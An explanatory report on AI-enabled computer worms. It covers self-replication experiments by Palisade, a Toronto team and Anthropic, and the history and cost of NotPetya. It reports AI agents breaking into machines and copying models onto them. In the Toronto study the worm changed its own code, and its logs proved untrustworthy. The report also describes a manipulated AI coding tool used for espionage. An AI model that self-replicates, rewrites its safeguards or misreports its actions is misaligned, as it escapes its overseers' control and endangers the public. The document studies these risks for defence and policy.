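# Who would release an uncontrollable AI cyberweapon, and what holds attackers back

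## What is an uncontrollable AI cyberweapon, and can one be built?

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without the attacker having to break into each one. Worms date from the 1980s, and two that struck in 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya, may be the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. In a newer kind, the AI worm, an AI model chooses targets and methods as the worm spreads, whereas an older worm repeats the methods its author wrote into it. An AI worm becomes an uncontrollable weapon when its user cannot reliably aim, predict or recall it after release. Such a weapon could harm its own user, who also owns computers or depends on people who do, so who would use one depends on motive at least as much as skill.

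A destructive worm needs an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control, and a payload, which does the intended harm, for instance by encrypting or wiping files. The exploit is usually the hard part. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed, and by the end of June other people had used them in both the WannaCry and NotPetya worms. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study for the research organisation GovAI, call exploits of this class "elite". An elite exploit needs no action by the victim, gives remote control with an administrator's privileges or higher, and works on more than ten million systems. They think making one is much harder than any other task in building a data-destroying worm.

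That judgement applies to worms whose code stays fixed, because Halstead and Righetti leave out worms that can rewrite themselves after release. They model a person who uses AI to make an exploit and then launches a worm that, like WannaCry, can't change its own code. An AI worm may not need an elite exploit. If it can find a different weakness on each machine it reaches, such as a reused password on one and unpatched software on another, no single flaw has to work on ten million machines.

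Command and control is the channel an attacker uses to direct software already on victims' machines. A kill switch is any mechanism, deliberate or accidental, that stops malicious software from spreading or acting. WannaCry contained an accidental one, which halted it after seven hours. Attribution means working out, and sometimes publicly stating, who carried out an attack. It affects motive because an attacker who expects to stay anonymous has less to fear from the victims.

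### Three ways to lose control

In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program intended to measure the size of the young internet. It carried no destructive payload. But Morris misjudged how often the program would copy itself onto machines that already had it, and the copies piled up until computers slowed drastically. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

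Morris could not predict what his worm would do or recall it once it was released. Targeting was hardly an issue for him, since he wanted the program to go everywhere. But targeting matters a great deal for a weapon, and NotPetya is the standard example of it failing. Russia directed that worm at Ukraine, and it did severe damage around the world.

AI worms differ from earlier worms mainly in being harder to predict. A conventional worm does what its code specifies, so a careful tester could in principle have caught Morris's mistake before release. A worm that decides what to do on each machine has no fixed list of actions to check, so testing can only sample its behaviour. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built such a worm at the University of Toronto and partner institutions and ran it inside a sealed network. On several occasions, the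 worm changed its own code after failing to break in or replicate. The researchers concluded that they could not rely on any safety mechanism within the worm's reach. They also stopped trusting the worm's own logs to show where it had been, and checked the machines directly.

To recall a cyberweapon, an attacker needs command and control, or a kill switch that works in every copy. Both are easier to arrange when the copies rely on something central, such as a server the attacker runs or a commercial AI service the vendor can cut off. The Toronto worm relied on neither. It used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so the model's developer cannot withdraw it. Copies on different machines shared the work, and when some went down, the rest could continue and reinfect cleaned machines.

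A weapon can fail in one of these ways without failing in the others. For example, its owner may be unable to recall a worm even if it never leaves the target's network. A worm with a working kill switch may still behave in ways its owner didn't expect in the hours before anyone uses the switch.

### Attackers, from hobbyists to the largest states

Whether an attacker could build an uncontrollable AI cyberweapon depends on their resources. Halstead and Righetti sort attackers into five threat actor levels, TA1 to TA5, adapting definitions the research organisation RAND published in 2024. Each level describes the most ambitious single operation an attacker at that level could mount.

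| Level | Typical actor | People | Time | Budget, up to | Estimated number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | About 1 million |
| TA2 | Individual professional hackers | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | 10,000–100,000 |
| TA3 | Well-known criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | 100–1,000 |
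| TA4 | Some leading cyber states, such as North Korea and Iran | 100, in a range of professions | A year | $10 million | 10–50 |
| TA5 | The most capable states, such as the US, China and Russia | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | About 5 |

The last column comes from a small survey and is only a rough guide. A state counts as one actor, however many hacking teams it runs. The scale measures actors' means rather than their intentions, so TA3 includes both ransomware gangs, which want to be paid, and terrorist groups, which may not care about money.

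The least capable attackers in the table were once more dangerous than they are now. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly launched worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems, according to Halstead and Righetti. Better security then put such attacks out of their reach, and states have carried out the major attacks of recent years. AI might make such attacks possible again for people in the first two or three rows, who are far more numerous.

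### What the experiments have shown

In 2025 AI models could do some of the tasks needed to replicate themselves. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested seven frontier models on a benchmark of these tasks and found that they could not yet do all of them. The models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves on it and to keep their access.

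By May 2026 several models could do the whole sequence, at least against easy targets. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Palisade Research placed an AI agent on one computer and a deliberately flawed web server on another. The agent had to break into the server, copy a complete AI model onto it and start the model running. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests.

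| Model directing the attack | Type | Runs, excluding refusals | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 47 | 19% |
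| Qwen3.5-35B | Open-weight | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open-weight | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 48 | 33% |

Claude Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for breaking in and installing Qwen3.5-122B, the largest open-weight model in the test. Claude could not copy itself because outside users of a closed model have no access to its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model). The Qwen models did copy themselves. The rates also exclude runs in which a model declined the task. GPT-5.4 declined 46 times out of 82, and counting those runs as failures lowers its rate from 33% to about 15%.

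Outside observers found the speed of the change more striking than any one figure. Casanova-Mazet, quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, called the trajectory the part that is "genuinely new".

A worm has to keep spreading from the machines it infects, so Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could attack other machines. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 9% of runs at the second step and 6% at the third. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the opening instruction, and the researchers then stopped it.

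For an outbreak to grow, each copy must on average produce more than one further copy. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs more than three targets within reach, or repeated tries at the same ones. At 6%, it needs about seventeen. Palisade also gave its agents the name of each target, and each target had a single simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where they would seldom be found on a real server. Air and colleagues expect the main obstacle outside the laboratory to be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with the costly chips that a large model needs. Moving the model is also conspicuous, since the largest one they used is about 119 gigabytes.

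The Toronto experiment, published in June, shows how far persistence can make up for a poor success rate. Guan and colleagues released their worm into a simulated company network of 33 machines, made up of Linux servers, Windows systems and small internet-connected devices. They ran the test 15 times for seven days each, and no human directed the worm. On average it took full control of 23.1 machines and put working copies of itself on 20.4, or 61.8% of the network. (The paper also gives the share of the network taken over as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70%. The 73.8% figure fits only if the total is the 31.3 machines whose weakness the worm had correctly identified.) Copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most.

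Across all the runs, Guan and colleagues logged 954 attempts on machines. The worm identified the right weakness in 785 of them, gained control in 346 and replicated in 306, or roughly one attempt in three. It still got through most of the network because other copies retried the machines where earlier attempts had failed. The worm used a small AI model from 2025, which its makers had published for anyone to download and the researchers had not retrained.

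The worm could also exploit flaws that were made public after its model was trained. The team set up three extra machines with flaws published in April and May 2026 and gave the worm the published advisories. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Organisations often take weeks or months to install a patch. WannaCry and NotPetya both used a flaw whose fix had already been available for months.

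Much of the attention to the Toronto paper has gone to the idea of a worm that runs its AI model on its victims' computers, so that each new infection costs the attacker nothing. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the worm can spread. In the 15 main runs, the researchers had too few graphics processors (the chips that run AI models) to give every simulated machine its own, so all copies of the worm drew on a shared pool. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a captured machine and launched a new copy in 68.8% of 32 attempts. Each part worked, but the main runs did not combine them, and Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the spreading times may be optimistic for an attacker who starts with one suitable computer.

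A more basic objection is that the network was built to be vulnerable. Every machine had at least one planted flaw, none ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and each could reach all the others. Guan and colleagues accept this. Their figures measure how well the worm handles vulnerable machines, not how many it would find in a well-kept company or how long it would last once somebody was looking for it. They expect that even simple partitions between parts of a network would hold it back substantially. The worm also took about five days to reach half of the machines, which would give defenders a long time to notice it. On the other hand, the team deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding, and a hostile builder would add one.

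### From data centres to television boxes

Both the Palisade and the Toronto worms need machines with powerful chips, which limits where they could run. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study of whether that limit would hold, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the researchers bought 15 Android television boxes at about $55 each and divided a 26-billion-parameter model among them, because no single box had enough memory to hold it. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) a second, so a 300-word answer would take around a quarter of an hour.

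People set up that arrangement by hand. Having a model install another one unaided on unfamiliar hardware is harder, but according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事*, a report in the Chinese technology press, a small model with 9 billion parameters set up a similar-sized one on eight of nine types of device. Small models could not, however, link together the steps of finding other machines, copying files to them and getting a working AI model running on each. In a test on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, the only open-weight model to do all three was GLM-5.2, a larger system from the Chinese company Z.ai. It spread an 8-billion-parameter model rather than itself, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other.

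Anthropic's researchers estimated from the recent pace of improvement that a small model would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They also found that small models improved during the outbreak when they left notes for later copies. Success at the installation step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

A worm of this sort would spread slowly. Anthropic expects the number of infected devices to double every few days, whereas WannaCry hit hundreds of thousands of systems within days. If the number doubled every three days, one infected device would become two million in about nine weeks, provided that nobody interfered and the supply of weak devices held out. Two million is a realistic ceiling, because Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices that were mostly cheap television boxes and routers, passed that size at its peak. 量子位 reports the researchers' estimate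 that an AI worm with a network that large could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, with a combined output equal to some 40 high-end data-centre chips. That is little computing power by the standards of 2026, but the worm's strength would be that it has no off switch.

Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, rejected the headline outright. Nolan quotes him objecting that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, that the programs were told to spread, and that the target machines required no password. Anthropic disclosed the last point. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the tests were simplified and left out some security steps. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the paper's conclusion: "We don't yet have a full rogue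 replicator".

Kurtzer's objection about the unlocked machines is right, and the eight-machine result is best read as a test of installation without the break-in. The objection that the model was instructed to spread is weaker. It would matter if the question were whether a model spreads unprompted, but a human attacker would give the same instructions. The Toronto and Palisade teams did include the break-in. None of the three studies tested a small model on household devices that had to break in and find its own targets while defenders were at work.

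Lack of money is unlikely to stop people. Renting the hardware for Palisade's smaller models costs $1 to $2 an hour, which is within a TA1 hobbyist's budget, and the software that ran the agents is free. The Toronto worm took more resources, with six researchers on the paper and 30 graphics processors for their test network. Much of its performance also came from custom software around the model, whose details the researchers have withheld. That looks more like a TA3 effort than a hobbyist's, though such software has to be written only once. Halstead and Righetti judge that AI models became dramatically better at writing exploits in 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. They find it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model without safeguards would let many moderately skilled hackers make elite exploits.

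### Has anyone found one in the wild?

The people who built these worms in the laboratory believed they were the first. Air and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they knew of no earlier end-to-end demonstration of an AI model breaking into a machine and copying itself there. In June Guan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated a worm that reasons about its targets, replicates and runs on stolen computing power. Their own prototype has never left its sealed network. In October Nolan still described self-copying AI on household devices as possibly months away. These statements don't rule out a worm that was discovered later or one that nobody has noticed.

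Attackers already use AI agents, but they keep control of them. Guan and colleagues describe an espionage operation, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which a manipulated copy of the company's coding tool did 80–90% of the work by itself. Human operators stepped in at four to six decision points in each campaign, and the tool ran on Anthropic's own service, so the company could shut it off.

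## What did NotPetya cost its victims, and what did it cost Russia?

NotPetya, which Russian military intelligence released on 27 June 2017, is the best-documented case of an attacker giving up that kind of control. It is the closest thing to a real-world test of what happens to a state that releases a destructive worm it can't call back, though it was not an AI worm. It did damage in more than 60 countries, including Russia, and several governments publicly blamed Moscow.

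### Into Ukraine and out again

The US Justice Department's *Indictment* (2020) gives the most detailed account. It charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, all from a unit that security researchers call Sandworm. No court has ruled on the charges, though several governments had already reached the same conclusion about who was responsible.

The officers reached their victims' computers through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to send tax information to their government. The program regularly checked a central server for updates, and by April 2017 the officers could tamper with them. They altered update files on 14 April, 15 May and 21 June. The April file gathered the identification numbers (similar to tax numbers) of the organisations using each computer, but did no damage. The officers looked up some of these numbers to see which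 organisations had installed the file.

On 27 June, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, the officers diverted the update traffic to a server they controlled in France. From 12:14 to 3:31 p.m. Moscow time, computers that requested an update received NotPetya instead.

Inside a network, the worm stole login details from one machine to get into others, and it carried two of the leaked NSA exploits. The stolen logins made it much harder to stop. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) point out in *Pirates without Borders*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, that the worm could take passwords from an unpatched computer and use them on patched ones. A company that had updated nearly all of its machines could still lose them.

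Six weeks earlier, WannaCry had scanned the open internet for victims. NotPetya spread only within networks, but company networks cross borders, so it still got out of Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti note that the worm entered Maersk, the Danish shipping company, through a single computer with M.E.Doc installed in its Ukrainian business. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, did not need to have M.E.Doc to be infected, because one of its computers was connected to the network of another organisation that already had the worm.

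Prosecutors date the American hospital's infection to 7:23 a.m. in Pennsylvania, or 2:23 p.m. in Moscow. NotPetya had therefore spread from Ukrainian tax software to the hospital in a little over two hours, and the server in France was still distributing copies.

Victims saw a message demanding $300 in bitcoin. The GRU officers had copied the look of Petya, a real piece of ransomware whose operators could unlock a victim's files after payment. Crosignani and colleagues explain that NotPetya did not keep track of the decryption codes, so victims who paid got nothing back. The damage was therefore irreversible, and the weapon was also hard to recall. A criminal who holds working keys can undo some of the damage if an attack goes too far, but the GRU could not have restored Maersk's files, or a Russian company's.

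### What the victims lost

Crosignani and colleagues searched company filings and about 4,500 news articles for listed firms that NotPetya hit directly. They found eight with usable data.

| Company | Reported cost | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Merck (US, medicines) | $670 million | Disrupted manufacturing, research and sales; unfilled orders, including for vaccines |
| FedEx (US, through its European subsidiary TNT Express) | $400 million | Service and invoicing delays that lasted more than six weeks |
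| Maersk (Denmark, shipping) | $300 million | 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs to reinstall in ten days; volume down 20% |
| Mondelez (US, food) | $180 million | $84 million for investigation and repairs, plus lost sales |
| Reckitt Benckiser (UK, consumer goods) | $117 million | Production, shipping and invoicing halted at several sites |
| Nuance (US, software) | $92 million | Failure of transcription services that hospitals used |
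| Beiersdorf (Germany, skin care) | $43 million | Days without email; delayed sales |
| WPP (UK, advertising) | $15 million | Limited damage, because its systems were not fully joined up |

These losses, as reported by the companies, come to $1.8 billion, but other counts differ a good deal. Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher writing for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, puts FedEx's loss at $1 billion and Merck's at about $1.7 billion. The Merck figure comes from insurance data and is two and a half times what the company reported. Insured losses are different from costs in company accounts, but a gap this large for one of the best-documented victims is reason for caution about every total that follows.

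Some of the harm barely shows up in the dollar figures. Heritage Valley spent a little over $2 million on its recovery, which would put it at the bottom of the table. But for about a week, its staff couldn't use their cardiology, radiology and surgery systems. They also couldn't see patients' histories and had to repeat laboratory tests before operations.

The same is true of Ukraine as a whole. A senior official there said that about 10% of the country's computers failed that day and half of those were beyond repair. The finance minister put the cost at 0.5% of GDP, or around $560 million. Halstead and Righetti cite both figures but distrust them, and quote the head of Ukraine's cyber police, who called such sums "rather arbitrary calculations". If the minister was roughly right, the whole country lost less money than Merck did. But average incomes in Ukraine were 10 to 20 times lower than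 in the other affected countries, so each dollar lost there probably did more harm.

### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

Most accounts of NotPetya give its total cost as $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti traced the number to Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, and found no published calculation behind it. The formal White House statement of February 2018 gave the cost only as "billions of dollars", as quoted in Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018).

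Crosignani and colleagues reached a similar total using a different method. They compared 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies with firms of similar size in the same countries and industries that had no such link. After the attack, the customers' profits as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group. By a conservative estimate, the customers lost $7.3 billion in total, four times what the eight companies lost themselves. The losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers.

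The suppliers of the eight companies suffered no significant loss, and neither did the customers' own customers. Many of the affected customers had cash or bank credit, which helped them keep up investment and employment. Afterwards, affected customers were more likely to take on new suppliers and to drop the ones the worm had hit.

Adding $7.3 billion to $1.8 billion gives $9.1 billion, which is close to Bossert's figure but doesn't firmly confirm it. The true figure could be higher, because the study leaves out all firms in Ukraine and Russia, as well as governments, hospitals and private companies. When Halstead and Righetti adjusted for the missing countries, they got about $17 billion. It could also be lower, because the study counts a sale as lost even when a rival made it or the same company made it three months later. When Halstead and Righetti instead scaled up from the Ukrainian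 finance minister's estimate, they got only $2.6 billion. They consider $3 billion to $10 billion plausible and lean towards the top of that range. "About $10 billion" is therefore a reasonable round number, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

The division of the cost between countries matters more for an attacker's motives than the total. Ukraine had about three-quarters of the infections but, on these figures, only about 6% of the financial loss. Nearly all the remaining loss fell on companies in countries Russia was not fighting, and some of those countries had the means to retaliate.

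NotPetya could also have been much worse. Halstead and Righetti estimate that a version built to spread everywhere in 2017 might have caused around $100 billion in damage. Their cruder methods gave anything from $25 billion, for replacing 5% of the world's computers, to $408 billion, for losing 0.5% of world GDP. They settled on $100 billion partly because Lloyd's, the insurance market, had published scenarios in which a similar worm did $85 billion to $193 billion in damage. They add that better security may have lowered the figure since 2017.

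### Damage inside Russia

The worm hit well-known Russian companies on the first day. Rosneft, the state-controlled oil producer, spoke of "serious consequences" for its systems, Fortune (2017) reported the next morning. According to a news digest by the lawyer Robert Amsterdam, Rosneft switched to a reserve system to protect its oil production, and the steelmaker Evraz also had trouble with its systems but kept producing. The consumer lender Home Credit closed all its Russian branches, according to a call-centre employee cited by Fortune (2017). Russia's central bank said the attack had infected banks' systems only in isolated cases. Johansmeyer's list of victims also includes Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and the medical laboratory chain Invitro.

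There is good evidence that the worm came back to Russia, but very little evidence of what it cost there, because no Russian company seems to have published its losses as Merck and Maersk did. Johansmeyer's estimate of $245 million may be the only one.

Johansmeyer begins with Maersk, which lost about 1% of its annual revenue, and Merck, which lost about 0.65% after insurance. Applying those percentages to the revenues of Rosneft and Sberbank gives a loss of $880 million to $1.4 billion. But neither Russian company had to stop its main business, so he takes 20% of the lower number, or about $180 million. He then adds $65 million for another 18 victims, several of which he infers from a security firm's count of infected companies in Russia and Ukraine together.

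The 20% is a guess, and Johansmeyer admits that any fraction would seem arbitrary. He also lowers the estimate by using Merck's loss after insurance, since an insured loss is still a loss to somebody. If he had used the $670 million that Merck reported, about 1.7% of its revenue, Maersk's 1% would be the lower of the two percentages, and the total for Russia would rise to roughly $385 million with every other step unchanged. Even that is only about 0.02% of Russian GDP in 2017. Johansmeyer tested his own estimate by tripling it and still concluded that the damage was too small to change Russia's calculations. The dollar figure is close to worthless as a measurement, but the conclusion holds under any reasonable change to it.

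Johansmeyer estimates that Russia lost 44 cents for every dollar Ukraine lost, which a Russian planner could see as a dismal result for a weapon aimed at Ukraine. But relative to the size of each economy, Ukraine's loss was about thirty times larger, so the planner could also see the result more favorably.

NotPetya's damage inside Russia hurt the country, but it also made Moscow's denial more plausible. Four days after the attack, Fortune (2017) reported that the Russian victims had led some security researchers to doubt Moscow's involvement. Russia made the same argument when it denied responsibility, according to Fortune (2018).

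### Did the officers know it would spread?

Halstead and Righetti describe the harm to companies in Russia as an unforeseen side effect of an attack on Ukraine. The worm's design partly supports this view. It got in through software that hardly anyone outside Ukraine had a reason to install, and it did not search the open internet for new targets. It is also hard to believe that military officers would knowingly disrupt their own country's largest oil company to create an alibi.

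Western governments took a harsher view. Prosecutors allege that the officers designed NotPetya to spread to other victims' connected networks, and that they acted "regardless of the consequences to innocent parties". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw signs of "a high level of planning, research and technical capability", according to the official statement in WiredGov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*. People who had studied Ukrainian tax software for months would have known that foreign companies pay tax in Ukraine too. WannaCry had also just spread worldwide using one of the same leaked exploits.

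According to the prosecutors, the altered updates and the diverted traffic together let the officers send commands to individual victims' computers. The officers could have used that access to damage Ukrainian organisations of their choosing. Instead they used it to release a worm, giving up control over where the damage would spread.

There were limits to what the officers could have known. The indictment suggests that the full list of affected organisations reached their server only on 27 June, with the diverted traffic. Even a complete list would have shown them only that Maersk had a Ukrainian business, not that one computer there could bring down 45,000 others. Prosecutors say two of the worm's developers celebrated after the release, but that proves little about what they knew, because the damage in Ukraine alone gave them reason to celebrate.

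The attackers probably expected the worm to leave Ukraine, did not much care, and badly underestimated how far it would spread. If so, an attacker can cause a worldwide disaster without wanting one. The damage in Russia is the part most likely to have surprised them. The British and American governments both called the attack "reckless", which fits this explanation better than "accidental" or "intended" would.

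### Who punished Russia, and when

Ukraine's security service blamed its Russian counterparts within four days. Everyone else took much longer.

| Date | Who acted | What they did | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2017 | Ukraine | Blamed Russian security services | 4 days |
| February 2018 | US, UK, Denmark, Australia, Canada and New Zealand | Publicly blamed Russia | 7½ months |
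| March 2018 | US Treasury | Sanctioned the GRU, partly for NotPetya | 8½ months |
| June 2018 | US Treasury | Sanctioned five Russian firms and three executives | About a year |
| July 2020 | European Union | Sanctioned the GRU unit behind the attack | 3 years, 1 month |
| October 2020 | US Justice Department | Charged six GRU officers | Almost 3 years, 4 months |

The first joint response was a set of statements in February 2018 from six governments, listed in Segal's (2018) *Cyber Week in Review*. The White House called NotPetya "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". When Government Executive asked what those would be, a national security official replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves." The Australian Government condemned the attack and spoke of strengthening its international partnerships. The Cipher Brief's column *Sanctions for NotPetya?*,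 from the same period, observed that the White House had so far "deployed words".

The sanctions that followed had little to restrict. The United States had already sanctioned the GRU in 2016 for interfering in its presidential election, so the March 2018 measure mostly repeated an existing penalty. The June sanctions responded to NotPetya "and other campaigns", according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Romanian companies hit by costly GRU-conducted NotPetya cyberattack*. The European Union's measures of July 2020, the first it had imposed for cyberattacks, froze any assets the unit held in Europe, but a military intelligence unit is unlikely to hold many there.

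In October 2020, the United States charged six GRU officers by name, published their photographs and described who had built which parts of the worm. Four of the six had worked on NotPetya. The wire fraud charges alone carried up to 27 years in prison, according to the Justice Department's press release, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. But all six men lived in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens. In practice, the charges mean that they can't safely travel to countries that cooperate with the United States.

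Blaming Russia for NotPetya gave insurers a reason to contest some victims' claims. Many insurance policies exclude acts of war, and insurers argued that an attack by the Russian military was one. Zurich, a Swiss insurer, refused a $100 million claim from Mondelez for this reason. Mondelez sued in 2018, and the two companies settled in 2022. Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies. A New Jersey court ruled in its favour in December 2021 because it read the exclusion as covering only traditional forms of warfare, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024. Lloyd's also told its insurers to exclude certain state-backed cyberattacks from new cyber policies. The disputes and the new exclusions cost Russia nothing, but bystanders may have to bear more of the loss from the next attack.

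### Restraint or near-impunity?

Some analysts think Russia learned restraint from NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti say that Russia has not released a worm since, and they know of no other state that has. They suggest that the harm to countries outside the war, and the anger it caused, may have made states less willing to use such weapons. They add that a lack of suitable exploits, or a preference for saving good ones for espionage, could also explain the absence of new worms.

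In October 2017, four months after NotPetya, a smaller piece of self-spreading ransomware called Bad Rabbit struck Ukraine and Russia, and the British government later blamed the GRU for it too. If Britain is right, NotPetya's spread to Rosneft and Sberbank did not deter the GRU from releasing another worm. But Bad Rabbit came before the joint statements and the sanctions, so it doesn't show whether those had any effect.

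Johansmeyer takes the opposite view. He writes that the victims outside the conflict made "no meaningful publicly visible response" and that Russia's own losses were trivial. On this reading, NotPetya showed that a state can do $10 billion of damage, mostly to bystanders, and get away with it.

The same GRU unit's next attacks fit this second reading better, at least for cyberattacks in general. The unit disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics on 9 February 2018, six days before the White House statement. In April, two months after six governments publicly blamed Russia, it targeted the international chemical weapons inspectors who were investigating the poisoning of a former Russian spy in England. In October 2019, well after the American sanctions, it defaced some 15,000 websites in Georgia. The Justice Department has since charged five GRU officers and a civilian with conspiring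 to hack the Ukrainian government. The penalties did not stop the GRU from attacking computers abroad.

But these later operations had chosen targets, so they are little evidence of whether Russia became warier of worms in particular. The penalties could hardly have had that effect, because the United States punished NotPetya together with election interference, the Olympic attack and much else. A Russian officer who read the indictment would learn that the Americans objected to the unit's whole way of working, but not that letting a weapon spread to bystanders brought its own penalty.

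If Russia did become more careful with worms, the weapon's drawbacks explain this better than the punishment does. NotPetya exposed a hidden route that Russian spies could have kept using to get into a large share of the companies that pay tax in Ukraine. It relied on leaked exploits, and more computers were patched against them every month. It also disrupted Russian companies, and no one has shown that the damage it did helped Russia in the war. John Demers, who announced the 2020 charges for the Justice Department, said that Russia had acted for "small tactical advantages and to satisfy fits of spite". An attacker who also thinks the advantages are small has a reason to choose another weapon, even if nobody punishes him.

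Johansmeyer goes too far, though, when he infers from the small losses in Russia that "cataclysmic self-harm is unlikely" and that governments should rethink their taboo on such operations. Russia's losses were small partly because NotPetya entered through Ukrainian software and spread only within networks. Neither limit would apply to an AI worm that found its own way into each new network. The light penalties are evidence of how governments respond to an attack by a nuclear-armed state, but they don't show that the next worm would do as little damage to the country that released it.

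## Why do most states avoid such weapons, and when might one use them?

As far as anyone outside government knows, no state has ever released a worm to do damage worldwide. Halstead and Righetti found no such case between 1998 and 2023, though they think the most capable states could probably have done it throughout that period. Russia's punishment for NotPetya was too light to explain this restraint. The main reasons must be that such a weapon would harm the state that released it and bring that state little gain.

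### Harm at home, retaliation from abroad

The most obvious risk is blowback, meaning harm to the attacker or its allies. Companies and ministries everywhere run much the same software, so a flaw that exposes millions of computers in an enemy country usually exposes many at home too.

The more a government has to lose, the more this should worry it. Suppose a worm did $100 billion of damage, as NotPetya might have if it had been built to spread everywhere, and the damage fell on countries in proportion to their economies. The United States, with about a quarter of world output, would lose around $25 billion, Russia about $2 billion, and North Korea almost nothing. Real damage would not spread so evenly, but the countries would probably rank in the same order.

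A state could try to protect itself by first fixing the flaw its weapon exploits on its own computers. But a fix sent to millions of companies soon reaches the enemy too, and telling only a few trusted organisations leaves the rest of the country exposed. No single fix would stop an AI worm that looks for a different weakness on each machine. In the opinion piece *AI worms*, Heinemeyer, an executive at the security company Darktrace, expects that states would struggle to keep such a worm out of their "own or allied territory". The point about allies is sound, although Darktrace sells defences against such attacks.

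Fear of retaliation is harder to weigh, because the victims of cyberattacks have retaliated so little. Players in crisis simulations, including national security experts, seldom escalate over a cyberattack alone, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication. The article's explanation is that cyber operations happen out of sight, so politicians can hide the damage for a while and avoid public pressure to respond. Anyone releasing an uncontrollable worm could not count on the same restraint, because nobody could hide the closure of ports and hospitals in dozens of countries. The victims would also include governments that had no part in the dispute.

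A separate War on the Rocks article, drawing on research with computer scientist Tyler Moore into the aftermath of major incidents, suggests that fears about the unintended consequences of cyberattacks may be exaggerated and that the effects may be temporary. This may well be true of past attacks, but none of them involved a worm that kept adapting after people began to fight it.

Accidental damage has widened a war before. In 1940, German bombers aiming for London's docks hit central London, which Hitler had put off limits. British bombers then attacked targets around Berlin and accidentally hit residential districts. The Blitz followed, apparently in retaliation. The worst equivalent today would be a worm that accidentally spread to computers connected to a nuclear-armed state's command systems. The operators would have very little time to work out that it was an accident.

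### The law on indiscriminate attacks

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. It bans any weapon that no one could use without breaking these rules. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual calls such weapons "inherently indiscriminate."

Few weapons fall under the ban, because an attacker can usually use even a crude weapon somewhere that only enemy forces are present. A worm could be allowed for the same reason if its user released it into a military network with no outside connections. In practice, a cyberweapon is discriminating only if its user can direct it at chosen targets and hitting them does little harm to anyone else. The second condition is often harder to meet, because computers depend on each other in ways an attacker can't see. For example, a country's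 health ministry might use the same mail server as its foreign ministry.

The user of an AI worm can instruct it to spare hospitals, but the instruction may not fit a situation the user didn't foresee, or the worm may fail to follow it because of a flaw in its training. If the risk of losing control is high enough, releasing the worm would arguably be unlawful however carefully the user worded the instructions. States that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review the legality of each new weapon. For an AI worm, reviewers would have to rely on tests that can cover only some of what it might do.

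These rules apply only in armed conflict. In peacetime spying and covert action, a government is bound mainly by its own laws and by a loosely defined duty to prevent serious harm to other states. The law also did not stop Russia from releasing NotPetya during its conflict with Ukraine. Legal limits probably matter most to governments whose officers need a lawyer's approval before an attack, and those governments were already unlikely to use an uncontrollable weapon.

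### Better uses for the same skills

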